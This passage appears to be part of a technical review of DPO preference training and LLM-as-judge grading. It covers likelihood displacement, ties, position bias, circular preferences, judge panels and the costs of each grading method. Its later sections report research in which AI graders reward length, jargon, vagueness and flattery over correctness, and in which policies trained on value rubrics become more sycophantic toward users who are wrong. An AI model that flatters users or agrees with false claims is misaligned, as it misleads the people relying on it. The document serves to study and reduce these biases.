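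The cause is how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and a token becomes more likely as its vector aligns more closely with the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−2, −1) for "Never" and (2, 2) for "Yes", where the first number represents agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), so the disagreement that the two words share cancels out. A step in that direction adds 2 to the raw score of "No", subtracts 2 from "Never" and adds 4 to "Yes". "Yes" becomes more likely relative to "No", even though it appeared in neither answer.

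For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

H_w and H_l are the sums of the policy's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A higher score means the answers are more similar and displacement is more likely. In their analysis of preference datasets, this score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

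The effect can make a model worse at what the training was meant to teach. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen answer.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the drop in chosen answers' probability to the way an update for one answer also affects others with similar meanings. In their test, one step of DPO on a single pair raised the chosen answer's probability as intended, but a step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen answers. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' finding, since they trained for many steps on their single prompt.

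Displacement is a particular concern for this method because a policy's own samples are often alike. It also makes the usual measure of progress less informative. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a policy can raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one in most pairs without producing better answers. Developers should therefore also track the chosen answer's log-probability.

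Several papers change the training method instead of the pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) studies alternatives to the KL penalty used to derive DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes training without gradients, by searching for small weight changes that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

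Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, instead weaken the push against rejected answers that are already very unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where s is the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the answer's tokens. At s = 0.20 the gate is 0.99 and the loss is almost ordinary DPO. At s = 0.05 it is 0.08, and the push nearly disappears.

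In tests on Pythia-410M, plain DPO lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 11.9 on average, making the answer about 150,000 times less likely. With the gate, the log-probability rose by 1.2. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew less than with plain DPO, but unrelated answers also lost far less probability. Cal-DPO, an existing method that pulls the log-ratios towards fixed targets, did almost as well, with a rise of 1.0. The size of the drop under plain DPO varies by model. It was only 0.06 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same data.

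It is less certain whether the gate improves answers. LLM judges preferred the gated policies in all comparisons, by 52.0 to 68.7 percent, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, and Mouiche and Bahi ran no standard benchmarks. The evidence for filtering by CHES is more direct so far, because it prevented a measured loss of refusals.

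## Should the grader score answers singly or compare them?

In *pointwise* grading, the grader scores each answer on its own, as in LLM-jp-4 and Apertus 1.5. In *pairwise* grading, it compares two answers and picks the better one. Pointwise grading takes less compute and always gives a consistent order, but it often gives several answers the same score. Pairwise grading nearly always produces a winner, but the grader sometimes picks it for a bad reason.

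### Why single scores tie

The judge in Landesberg's main benchmark used only about 20 different scores and tied 66.5 percent of same-prompt pairs, compared with 16.1 percent for the reference labels. On 99 percent of prompts, at least two answers shared the judge's top score, so best-of-4 nearly always picked at random among the tied answers.

Preference training suffers most when all four answers tie, because the prompt then yields no pair. Landesberg doesn't report how often this happened, but the tie rate sets a minimum. Unless all four answers tie, at most three of a prompt's six pairs can. If all four tie on a share *q* of prompts, then

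$$0.665 \le q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \ge 0.33$$

At least a third of the prompts therefore could not supply a preference pair.

Twenty different scores should have been enough to avoid most of these ties. If the judge had spaced them evenly over six standard deviations of its scores, and scores within each prompt had followed a bell curve, only about one pair in six would have tied, so the judge evidently used a few scores much more often than the rest.

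The order-preserving recalibration described earlier can't break these ties either, because it gives two answers with a score of 80 the same new score. Breaking the tie takes information besides the score. Landesberg tried adding answer length, which raised recovery by an average of 2.6 percentage points across five judges but lowered accuracy on untied pairs by 3.7 points. He concludes that length broke ties without tracking quality. However, random tie-breaking would not have raised recovery, so length probably carried a little information. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the newly untied pairs were the hardest ones.

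Landesberg also forced the scores onto a 20-value scale to test whether coarse scores were limiting recovery. Recovery stayed at 20.7 percent, and the tie rate barely moved, from 65.1 to 65.2 percent. He takes this as a sign that coarseness isn't the full explanation. But the scores already had only about 20 values, so the test changed almost nothing and can't show whether finer scores would help.

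### Two tests with opposite results

Landesberg then had a judge compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs for which he already had single scores. The judge could declare a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable.

| Grading method | Ties | Untied pairs in the right order | All pairs, with ties counted as half right | Recovery (best of two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
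| Comparisons | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the single scores tied but the reference labels differed. The comparisons produced a winner in 97.9 percent of them and were right 78.5 percent of the time, so they often detected differences that the single scores missed.

The change of method may not account for all of the improvement. As explained earlier, the stored single scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano rather than GPT-5. If GPT-5 made the comparisons, some of the gain comes from using a better judge. The set also includes 500 easy pairs in which one answer is deliberately unhelpful, and these inflate the results for both methods.

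Comparisons did worse in a stricter test, in which Landesberg used them to choose the best of four answers.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with single scores | Recovery with all six pairs | Recovery with four of the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

These samples are small. Scaling up the error in the 5,000-prompt benchmark suggests a margin of error of about 16 points either way with 100 prompts and 25 points with 40. Using the same prompts for both methods makes the differences between them more precise, but gaps of 14 and 11 points could still be chance. Oddly, both judges also did worse with six comparisons than with four. Six calls cover six pairs in only one order each, so any bias toward the answer in a particular position went uncorrected.

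Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a larger test on human-labelled pairs in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* and found that the better method depended on the judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's best accuracy was 90.5 percent with comparisons and 88.0 percent with single scores. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with single scores, at 79.3 percent against 74.2 percent. They suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both answers at once.

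### Verdicts that change with the order

A judge may give a different verdict when it compares the same two answers again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the task. About a third of the tasks had no such reversals, and more than a quarter had a reversal rate above 20 percent. The answers were deliberately close in quality, as a policy's own samples often are.

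*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard remedy is to grade each pair twice, once in each order, but the developer must then decide what to do when the verdicts disagree, and calling the pair a tie discards information.

Suppose that *d* is the judge's real preference for answer A, and *b* is the advantage of being shown first. If the two simply add up, the judge prefers A with probability

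$$p_1 = \sigma(d+b) \ \text{when A comes first}, \qquad p_2 = \sigma(d-b) \ \text{when A comes second}$$

The average of p₁ and p₂ is above one half exactly when *d* is positive, however large *b* is. With *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, the judge prefers A with probability 0.92 when A comes first and 0.18 when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 0.55, which correctly favours A.

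Wang and colleagues found that the way judgments from the two answer orders are combined can make a large difference. They let Llama-3.1-8B choose between "better", "equal" and "worse" on RewardBench. Accuracy was 56.7 percent when they took a verdict from each order and then combined the verdicts, and 73.1 percent when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. The two methods give the same result when the orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the orders disagreed.

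An average close to one half is still weak evidence. A developer can drop pairs with such averages from preference training, just as they can use a minimum margin to drop pairs with nearly equal scores.

### Preferences that run in circles

A judge that compares answers may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scoring each answer singly can't produce such a cycle, because numbers have an order.

If all three pairs go into the training set, they cancel out. At the first step of DPO, each pair has a weight of one half. Writing *g* for the gradient of an answer's log-probability, the total update is proportional to

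$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(g_A - g_B) + (g_B - g_C) + (g_C - g_A)\big] = 0$$

If only one of the pairs goes into the training data, it looks like any other pair, and the developer won't know that the other comparisons contradict it.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge comparing answers from three models prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in this way on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5 percent when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent, not far below the 25 percent expected from coin flips.

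Even the lower rates affect many prompts when each prompt has several answers. Four answers contain four groups of three, of which at most two can be circular. If 8.5 percent of the groups are circular, between 17 and 34 percent of prompts contain at least one circular group. That share could be higher for a policy's own samples, which are more similar to each other.

Position bias causes some of the circles. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96 percent of instructions. Grading both orders, rather than one chosen at random, reduced inconsistency by 17 to 44 percent for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some circles remained even when every verdict was the same in both orders, so the judge may apply different standards to different pairs.

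Changing the judge's prompt helped little. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist made circular preferences slightly rarer. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but made circular preferences more common, and letting it declare ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes removing circular preferences from judges' training data.

A developer can also compare every pair of answers and rank them by number of wins. This always gives an order, but it can still leave ties. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each has one win against the other two.

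### When a tie is the right answer

Avoiding ties is useful only when one answer is actually better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to judge only whether answers followed formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair followed all the instructions, but one was more assertive, wordy or flattering. Scoring the answers singly produced ties on 85 to 93 percent of the pairs, while comparing them produced ties on only 2 to 7 percent, even though the judge could declare a tie and saw both orders. If DPO had used the comparisons, it would have trained on most of these pairs, with labels unrelated to the instructions.

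In a second experiment, they took pairs of ordinary chat answers and rewrote the one that the judge had rated lower, adding one of the same three features. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when it compared the two answers and 9 percent when it scored them singly. The larger judges were about as easy to sway as the smaller ones. This doesn't prove that single scores are more accurate, since a grader that reacts less to style may also react less to real improvements, and some of the rewrites may have been improvements.

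*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy directly. It used ordinary answer pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences, and trick pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks better but doesn't follow the instruction.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs: single scores | Ordinary pairs: comparisons | Trick pairs: single scores | Trick pairs: comparisons |
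|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing answers worked better than scoring them singly on ordinary pairs and worse on trick pairs, though GPT-4o lost little on the trick pairs. The results exaggerate the weakness of single scores on ordinary pairs, because Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores there. These tie more often than the fine-grained scores they calculated from the judge's probabilities for the trick pairs.

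In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts examined on trick pairs, the judge's explanation correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer, yet the judge still chose that answer. PREPAIR, a proposed remedy, has the judge analyze each answer separately in writing before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trick pairs from 68.0 to 78.1 percent but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2 to 64.1 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on either set.

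### Finer scores from the same judge

Developers can break many ties without comparing answers by averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Apertus 1.5 does. Two answers may both have 8 as their most likely score, but if the remaining probability is on 7 for one and 9 for the other, their averages differ.

Wang and colleagues found that using a judge's average score was more accurate than using its most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, across four judges and several ways of grading. When judges scored each answer singly from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 percent of pairs, and the average picked the right answer in 72 percent of those.

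When GPT-4o was asked for a score from 1 to 99 instead, its most likely scores tied on 20 percent of pairs, slightly more than before, and the accuracy of its averages fell from 88.0 to 86.7 percent. A wider scale doesn't prevent ties if the judge keeps giving the same few scores.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also reports that scores calculated from probabilities usually beat the single most likely score, and that the best range of scores varies with the judge and the dataset. A developer therefore has to test the scale on the task at hand.

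Asking the judge to explain its score first can undo the benefit of averaging, because after writing an explanation it tends to put almost all the probability on one score. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of average scores on RewardBench by a mean of 6.5 points across the four judges, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o. Landesberg likewise found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 39 to 35 percent on 300 prompts. Wang and colleagues tested only brief explanations, so their result may not apply to judges trained to reason at length.

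The method also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. These probabilities are also a poor measure of confidence. In Landesberg's test on 490 pairs, when the judge put more than 80 percent probability on answer A, the average was 98 percent, but A was better only 61 percent of the time. When he instead asked the judge to state a probability, the stated values above 80 percent averaged 88 percent, and A was better 76 percent of the time. Stated probabilities are therefore better for deciding which comparisons to discard.

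### Grading several times

Another way to get finer scores is to grade each answer several times and average the results. On 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99 to 29 percent, but raised accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. These figures may be unreliable, because 48.4 percent is surprisingly high for a judge that almost always had to break a tie at random.

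A simple model shows why the gain is limited. Let *s* be the share of the within-prompt variance in single scores that stays the same from one grading to the next. The rest is random noise, and averaging *m* gradings divides its variance by *m*. If one grading has a within-prompt correlation *r* with the labels, the average has

$$r_m = \frac{r}{\sqrt{s + (1-s)/m}}$$

When *r* is 0.27 and *s* is 0.5, five gradings raise the correlation to 0.35. No number of gradings can raise it above 0.38, because repetition removes the judge's random errors but not the mistakes it makes every time.

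The developer also needs fewer gradings if only the close calls are repeated. Landesberg simulated a rule that graded each answer once and then regraded the top two up to three times, unless one already led by at least 10 points out of 100. Accuracy was 51.0 percent with 7.7 gradings per prompt, almost as good as the 51.4 percent with 20.

Comparisons may need more repetition. In Yagubyan's test, the grader had to compare the same pair 11 times for its majority verdict to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of 50 comparisons. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

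### Panels of judges

A panel of models could correct a single judge's consistent mistakes if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged how short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 items, and each item had labels from 100 people.

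If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

On the first dataset, the correlation between judges' errors (φ) was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 2.0, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would reach only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in 1,000.

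The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0, 77.7 and 88.7 percent of items in the three datasets, and the best single judge on 71.8, 84.2 and 91.2 percent. Weighting the votes by accuracy or using more elaborate voting methods helped little. Kohli found about the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a task closer to preference grading.

However, Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge. A developer without such labels might pick a weaker judge, and a panel offers some protection against that. Combining scores can also work better than counting votes. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that weights the judges' score probabilities differently for each example. It beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 settings, though the average gain was only 0.04 in rank correlation.

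### What each method costs

The cost of comparisons grows quickly with the number of samples. The table counts the judge calls for each prompt.

| Method | Calls for 4 answers | Calls for 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the whole list at once | 1 | 1 |
| Score each answer once | 4 | 12 |
| Score each answer five times, or once by each of five judges | 20 | 60 |
| Find the best and worst by knockout, in both orders | 8 | 32 |
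| Compare all pairs, in one order | 6 | 66 |
| Compare all pairs, in both orders | 12 | 132 |

Using the judge's score probabilities instead of its most likely score adds no calls. Each comparison uses more tokens than a single score because the judge has to read two answers. In Landesberg's best-of-4 test, comparing all the pairs took 1.5 times as many calls as scoring each answer singly and 2.1 to 2.4 times as many tokens. For the smaller Apertus model's 2.9 million answers, comparing all pairs in both orders would take about 32 million calls.

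A knockout tournament is enough if the developer only wants to pair the best answer with the worst. With four answers, the judge compares them in two pairs, then compares the winners to find the best and the losers to find the worst. This takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs but is less robust, because one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

Ranking the whole list at once takes the fewest calls and can work well with a strong judge. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank six MT-Bench answers in one call, it ordered 86.8 percent of the labelled pairs correctly. Single scores reached at most 83.6 percent, and comparisons at most 87.3 percent. But this method had the worst position bias of the list-ranking methods they tested, and correcting for it takes more calls with the answers in a different order.

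None of these experiments trained a policy on the resulting preferences, so a developer has to choose a method by its grading accuracy and the compute it needs. Single scores averaged over the judge's probabilities are a sensible default, especially with a small judge or many samples. With a strong judge, a developer could then compare the chosen and rejected answers in both orders, which adds two calls per prompt, and drop the pair if the comparison contradicts the scores.

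## Which features other than quality do AI graders reward?

AI graders tend to give extra credit to answers that are long, neatly formatted, full of jargon, vague or flattering to the user, and some favour answers from related models. Experiments show that the trained model picks up the grader's preferences about length and, to a small extent, about agreeing with users. Most of the evidence on the other features covers only how graders score answers, not how training on those scores changes the model.

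A feature counts as a bias only if the grader rewards it more than trusted reviewers would. A grader is right to give extra points for a numbered list that makes a recipe easier to follow.

### Why a small bias adds up

Suppose that a grader's score is the sum of the answer's quality q, a bonus b for some feature f such as length, and random noise ε:

$$S = q + b\,f + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting the prompt's averages, marked with bars, gives

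$$S - \bar S = (q - \bar q) + b\,(f - \bar f) + (\varepsilon - \bar\varepsilon)$$

If a prompt calls for long answers, a grader that favors length scores all of them too high, but this shared bonus cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared. The extra bonus for being longer than the other answers remains, and it favors longer answers on every prompt.

If a grader picks the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, then 600 of 1,000 such pairs push the policy towards the longer answer and 400 towards the shorter, a surplus of 200. For a feature that doesn't affect the grader's choices, chance typically leaves a surplus of about 32 in either direction. With 150,000 pairs, roughly the size of the LLM-jp-4 datasets, the surplus for length is 30,000, while chance leaves about 390. The bias is therefore easier to distinguish from chance in a larger dataset.

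A 60 percent preference for the longer answer means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the DPO loss on such a pair is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by log(1.5)/β. At that minimum, training has multiplied the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by 2.25 if β is 0.5, and by about 58 if β is 0.1.

Pairing the highest-scored sample with the lowest protects against random errors but strengthens a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers. In the bell-curve model used earlier, if a grader picks the longer of two random answers 60 percent of the time, its scores have a correlation of 0.31 with length. When that grader scores four equally good answers, the highest-scored one is longer than the lowest-scored one 68 percent of the time.

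### Five features, tested one at a time

Long answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence that graders reward length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared two versions of the same answer. A language model rewrote an answer to make it wordier, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both versions had gone through the rewriter, so they differed mainly in the feature. For each feature, three people compared the versions in each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice was the reference label. The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

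The graders preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the wordy version 60.1 percent of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. In one pair, the vague answer says that exercise "supports health", while the specific one explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation.

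The strong preference for lists was mostly harmless by this standard, because people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of those pairs. Reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50 percent of the time, but the LLM judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time.

Human labels may be one source of these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Those answers may have been better in other ways, but the labels don't directly identify which difference led to the choice. In the controlled pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices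 and −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found grading biases involving lists, jargon and vagueness, but they did not train a policy to see whether it would learn them. A policy probably could learn such a bias easily. In the earlier experiment with section headings, a policy trained with DPO on a preference for three headings over two wrote answers with 81 headings, although the labels came from a fixed rule rather than an AI grader.

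### Training the grader on counterexamples

A developer can try to remove a bias by training the grader on examples in which the answer with the favored feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the edited pairs. The table shows how this changed the share of comparisons in which the models disagreed with the human majority.

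| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The average fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The two increases, for lists and flattery, are overcorrections. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so training against those features moved the models away from human preferences. A developer should therefore compare the grader's preferences with people's before deciding to correct for a feature.

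Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for such features. A large model rewrites the wrong answer in a pair so that it shows a particular feature, and the feature counts as a bias if it raises the judge's error rate on a set of questions with known answers. They found between 14 and 48 biases per judge, including preferences for novel information and for exact matches with a source text. Some of these are probably due to chance, because any increase in errors counted as a bias. But the rewritten answers raised error rates by an average of 6.9 points across seven judges.

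They then used DPO to train two of the judges on UltraFeedback pairs whose rejected answers showed these features. Error rates on RewardBench fell from 14.3 to 13.3 percent for Mistral-7B and from 21.5 to 20.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the original UltraFeedback pairs instead raised them to 20.6 and 23.2 percent. The counterexamples did more to prevent damage from the training data than to improve the starting models. Lai and colleagues tested the models only as judges, so the effect on the models' own answers is unknown.

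### Longer answers, and sometimes shorter ones

Length can overwhelm a small judge. When Lai and colleagues had rejected answers rewritten to about twice their length, a Llama judge's error rate on RewardBench rose from 24.9 to 58.5 percent and a Mistral judge's from 34.7 to 65.7 percent. Cutting the same answers back to roughly their original length brought the rates down to 24.6 and 29.9 percent. (Mistral's starting figure differs from the one above, so the two tests evidently used different settings.)

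More capable judges can be better at telling padding from useful detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on 50 answers padded without new facts and 25 complete answers cut to about 40 percent of their length. Claude marked padding down slightly, with a bias of −0.12 where zero means indifference, and preferred the complete answer 96 percent of the time. All five judges could recognise completeness when the longer answer was better, so a preference for longer answers is not always a mistake.

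Geng and colleagues' delta learning experiment offers some evidence that a policy picks up the grader's preference. They trained two policies on the same answers, one with GPT-4o's labels and the other with the larger model's answer always marked as chosen. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. They attribute this to the judge's preference for length, which is plausible because only the labels differed, but they did not test the explanation separately.

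A judge can also prefer short answers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used DPO to make a model's writing sound more like speech. The judge chose the shorter answer in 68 percent of the pairs on which its verdicts agreed. After training on 240 pairs, the policy's median answer was 75 characters long, although the prompt asked for about 300.

Balancing the dataset so that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall did not help, because DPO learns from the difference within each pair. Matching lengths to within 30 characters in every pair still gave a median of only 170 characters. Colloquial writing tends to be brief, so a policy that learned the style also learned some of the brevity. A further adjustment, which gave up some of the judge's preference to stay closer to the typical features of the data, raised the median to 213 characters and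 kept the spoken style. A stronger version reached 246 characters but lost the style.

LLM-jp-4's length filter is much looser than this, so the policy could still learn a length preference from the remaining pairs. Such a preference can also arise without a judge. When Curci and colleagues paired answers from Qwen3-4B with answers from Qwen3-0.6B, the larger model's answer was longer in 82 percent of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. In the original preference data for OLMo2-1B, the chosen answer was longer in only 55 percent of pairs.

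### Penalising length in the loss

Instead of removing pairs, a developer can put length into the loss. R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, subtracts α points of reward for each token, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where |y| is the length of an answer. If the chosen answer is longer, the added term is positive, the loss is already lower, and the pair pushes the policy less.

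The penalty can easily be too strong. In the case of the earlier grader, which picks the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, let the lengths differ by 200 tokens and α be 0.01. At the first training step, a pair that favours the longer answer has a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, and a pair that favours the shorter one has a weight of 0.88. The total push towards short answers is about five times the push towards long ones. An α of 0.002 would balance them, but the right value depends on the length gap and the strength of the bias.

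*BA-DPO* (2026) reports an overcorrection of this kind on MultiPref, a human-labeled dataset. R-DPO removed 77 to 89 percent of the length that plain DPO had added, but the policy then preferred the shorter answer even where the human labels did not favor it. SamPO, another length-control method, produced longer answers than plain DPO. A method designed to handle disagreement among annotators had no effect because the annotators shared the bias.

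*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), by contrast, reports that R-DPO shortened answers by only 6 percent and that subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened them by 1 percent. Its policies trained over several rounds, which gives a bias more chances to grow.

It is also hard to tell whether a policy that writes shorter answers is better. For the larger of the two models in *BA-DPO*, an LLM judge's scores rose with the answer length of each training method, from 4.9 for the untrained model to 6.7 for SamPO. The proposed method scored 6.1 and plain DPO 6.5, but the judge's preference for length could account for the difference. *BA-DPO* therefore relies on how well each policy's log-ratios predict human labels on new pairs, which needs no judge.

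### Style and correctness

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI judges put style first. Feuer and colleagues changed the answers of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with a fixed baseline. The model's score fell by 8 percent when the answers became bland and repetitive, 13 percent when each contained one important factual error, 63 percent when they were as short as possible, and 96 percent when they were sarcastic.

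The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the sarcastic rewrite changed the whole answer and the factual error changed only one point. A developer would still want a judge to penalise a false central claim more than brevity.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness before giving an overall verdict. Across the tested models, the style score correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, correctness at 0.88 and conciseness at 0.11. These correlations compare averages for whole models, so they don't show that style determined the order of two answers to the same prompt. The judges are also two years old. Still, the result suggests that a judge asked to rate correctness may not give it much weight in the overall verdict.

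Remeli and Hardt's more recent work on repetition shows that surface features can decide a grader's verdict when two answers are equally correct. They took 500 pairs of answers from a set of reasoning tasks, added copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer in each pair, and had o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, judge the pairs. When both answers were right or both were wrong, o3 picked answer A 65 percent of the time without added repetition, 29 percent when A repeated itself, and 81 percent when B did. Training on these verdicts would therefore teach a policy to stop after its answer, which is reasonable.

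When only one answer was correct, the effect nearly disappeared, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The judge apparently chose by correctness when it could, and otherwise by surface features.

Correctness often can't separate a policy's own samples, because on easy problems all four samples are usually right. Any preference pair from such a prompt must then be based on another feature. Repetition is a sensible tie-breaker, but the grader could also use length or tone. A developer can avoid this by grading with a checking program, which would give all four samples the same mark and produce no pair.

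Remeli and Hardt also found that correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed their model rankings. This is reassuring for leaderboards but, as explained earlier, provides little evidence about individual preference pairs.

### Flattery written into the grading instructions

*Sycophancy* is agreement with a user who is wrong or who needs to hear an objection. Agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic, so testing for sycophancy requires knowing whether the claim is true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of about 3,300 messages that invite agreement, each labeled by whether the user's claim is valid. An automated grader marks each reply as appropriate or inappropriate agreement, and it matched human labels on about 92 percent of test cases.

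They used this set to test whether the grading instructions can make a policy sycophantic. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a *rubric*, a list of grading criteria, for each. Although the request didn't mention sycophancy, the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, a second rubric favoured the opposite. With a neutral condition, this made 41 training runs, all using GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B with an LLM judge.

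| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement with rubrics that favour the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

At the end of training, policies trained with the rubrics that favoured a value agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of messages, compared with 36.9 percent for the opposite rubrics and 37.9 percent for the neutral one. The rubrics that favoured a value led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites for all 20 values, with the largest difference, 6 points, for supportiveness. The gap was still growing when training stopped.

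The paired runs differed only in the rubric, so they are unusually direct evidence that a judge's bias reaches the policy. They are less useful for estimating how large the problem is in practice, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that were likely to make a judge reward agreement. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The researchers also tested only one small model, and trained it with reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

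Removing rubric lines that reward validation and adding ones that reward justified correction seems to prevent extra sycophancy better than it removes what the model already has. In these runs, rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value lowered inappropriate agreement by only about 1 point compared with the neutral rubric.

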